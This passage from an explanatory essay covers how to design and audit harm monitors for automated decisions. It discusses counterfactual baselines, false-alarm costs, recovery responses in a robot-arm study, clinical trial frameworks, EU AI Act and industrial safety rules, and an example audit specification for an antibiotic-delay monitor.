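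False alarms also create safety risks. Ye notes that operators who lose trust in a shutdown system may bypass it, and that each needless restart is another chance for human error. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the example of an airbag that inflates during normal driving.

### A rule in two parts

Another approach is to sound the alarm if the action is worse than a named fallback by more than 5 points, or if no safe course would be left afterwards. The first test catches actions that add risk, and the second is meant to catch actions that use up the last chance to avoid harm.

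The four-decision table doesn't contain enough information to run this rule. Its best-path column gives the risk of the best alternative to the action, including options that aren't available, and doesn't show what anyone could still do after the action. The rule needs a fallback for each decision, the lowest risk that is really achievable before and after the action, and a limit below which a course counts as safe. With 5% as the limit, the missing figures (also invented) might be:

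| Decision | Fallback | Risk of fallback (%) | Lowest achievable risk before (%) | Lowest achievable risk after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Brake in lane | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Delete the folder | Keep the folder | 1 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Wait two hours | Start antibiotics now | 10 | 9 | 16 |
| Operate | Continue present treatment | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Taken literally, the second part flags all four actions, because none leaves a course with a risk of 5% or less. It misses no harms but raises one false alarm, for the operation, even though the patient had no safe course to begin with. This is no better than the best path alone.

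The designers can fix this by flagging an action only if it removes a safe course that was really available. The second part then flags the deletion and the car's action, which removes the chance to steer around the obstacle. The first part flags the deletion and the antibiotic delay. Neither part flags the operation, so the amended rule makes no errors on these figures.

The rule's result still depends on the choice of fallback. If the designers use inaction for every decision, the rule misses one harm, the delay. The delay scores zero on the first part, and the second part doesn't count it either, because even the best treatment carries a 9% risk, so the patient has no safe option to lose.

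### What a monitor needs to know about recovery

Finding out whether a safe course remains can take a lot of testing. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated robot arms by saving the state of each run at regular intervals and restarting it repeatedly from the saved points. In some restarts the robot carried on. In others it first followed a fixed recovery script, freezing its arm, releasing any object it was holding and backing away. A point counted as recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the robot had at least a 50% chance of finishing its task.

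One robot model failed in 66 runs. Only 14 of these failures were recoverable at some point if the robot carried on, but 34 were if the monitor could use either response. However, when the researchers weakened the same model by adding noise to its movements, using the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43. In a side test with another model, changing how long the robot had left to finish changed the verdict on 29 of 55 failures. A monitor therefore has to account for which responses are installed, how well each works and how much time remains.

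Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when acting on an alarm is worthwhile. If an alarm stops the robot and resets the task, the highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor pays for itself is

p / (1 − p) × d × s / c

where p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures the monitor catches, s is the saving from each catch and c is the cost of each false alarm. One of their monitors sounded the alarm when the arm had stopped making progress. In its tests, 13.7% of runs failed and the monitor caught 88% of the failures. Stopping a failed run early saved only 0.09 times the cost of a reset, while a false alarm cost 1.24 resets, including the new attempt. The break-even rate was therefore about 1%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, so never intervening would have been cheaper.

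This result counts against the monitor but not against monitoring dangerous actions, because every failure in the study was a robot running out of time. If each failure also caused damage worth ten resets, and every correct alarm came early enough to prevent the damage, the same formula would give a break-even rate of about 50%.

The response to an alarm can matter as much as the alarm itself. Using the recovery script instead of a reset made the alarms' negative effect 3 to 13 times smaller, but the main tests still did not show that any monitor was better than none. In the invented car example, an alarm reduces the risk from 20% to 2% if it makes the car steer, but raises it to 90% if it only cancels the braking.

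### What existing rules ask for

None of the rules and guidelines below calls for a counterfactual baseline by name, but together they cover most of what an auditor would need.

The closest match comes from medical statistics. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, recommend describing the randomized trial that would answer the question, even if nobody will ever run it. The description must include who is eligible, the treatment strategies, how patients are assigned to them, the outcome, when follow-up starts and ends, and how to compare the results. For a monitor, the strategies are the proposal and the baseline, each with its continuation policy. Follow-up starts at the branch point and ends at the horizon. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* describes a 21-item checklist, published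 in 2025, for reporting these components and the main assumptions.

Hernán and colleagues also show how much detail a strategy needs. If the plan is to take a drug unless it causes serious side effects, a patient who stops because of them is still following the plan, but one who stops because they dislike the doctor isn't. Similarly, "continue the present treatment" is incomplete until it specifies what the doctors do if the patient gets worse.

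The EU's AI Act is less specific about comparisons. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, developers must test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds defined beforehand. Its *Annex IV* page says the documentation must include the reasons and assumptions behind key design choices, test reports signed by the people responsible, and a plan for monitoring the system after it goes on the market. A developer could meet these requirements without stating what the harm score compares an action with.

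These duties don't yet apply. An amendment postponing them took effect in July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the provisional deal behind the amendment set a start date of December 2027 for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure and August 2028 for safety components in products covered by other EU safety laws.

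Two industrial rules address some of the gaps. Ye points out that IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, requires a written maximum rate of needless shutdowns for each safety function. Few monitors for software agents have an equivalent. The European Commission's railway regulation requires a named party to take responsibility for the risk assessment and an independent body to check it. That body may not dictate which permitted method the company uses, but the company must show that it applied its method properly. The same division of work would suit a monitor, with the designers choosing the baseline and the auditor testing whether their reasons are sound.

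### What to write down for an auditor

The written specification should let an auditor recalculate any score and find out who decided what it means. For the antibiotic monitor, it might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Default continuation: antibiotics now, as the current protocol requires, with the protocol's own rules for allergies and for patients who get worse |
| Owner | The head of the infection team, by name, who signs every change |
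| Branch point | The first proposal to delay treatment for this patient |
| Horizon | Death from any cause within 30 days of that proposal |
| Threshold | Alarm above 5 percentage points, with no more than two false alarms per ward per week |
| Evidence for a change | Results from routine checks, each with a limit and a planned response |

The branch point is the first proposal, so that a series of short delays counts as one long delay. Similarly, when a company decides whether a change is significant, the railway regulation requires it to also consider recent safety-related changes that it had judged too small to matter.

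The outcome is death from any cause because a narrower outcome can miss the harm of waiting. If the monitor counted only deaths from drug reactions, it would count patients who died of infection before treatment as unharmed.

The owner should be someone who is responsible for patients' care and has the authority to change the baseline. A software supplier judged on the number of alarms would have a reason to choose a lenient baseline.

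The last entry needs numbers agreed before the monitor goes into service. The owner might review the baseline if the death rate under prompt treatment differs from the forecast by more than 2 percentage points over six months, or if independent reviewers would have stopped more than one in 50 of the delays that the monitor allowed. The owner should also check whether at least 90% of patients receive antibiotics as quickly as the protocol requires. If the hospital becomes slower and the monitor keeps learning from its records, the baseline risk might rise from 10% to 12%. The score for a two-hour wait would then fall from +6 to +4, and the alarm would stop sounding because ordinary care had got worse. The specification should therefore require the owner to switch the baseline from the hospital's current practice to the protocol as soon as fewer than 90% of patients are treated on time.
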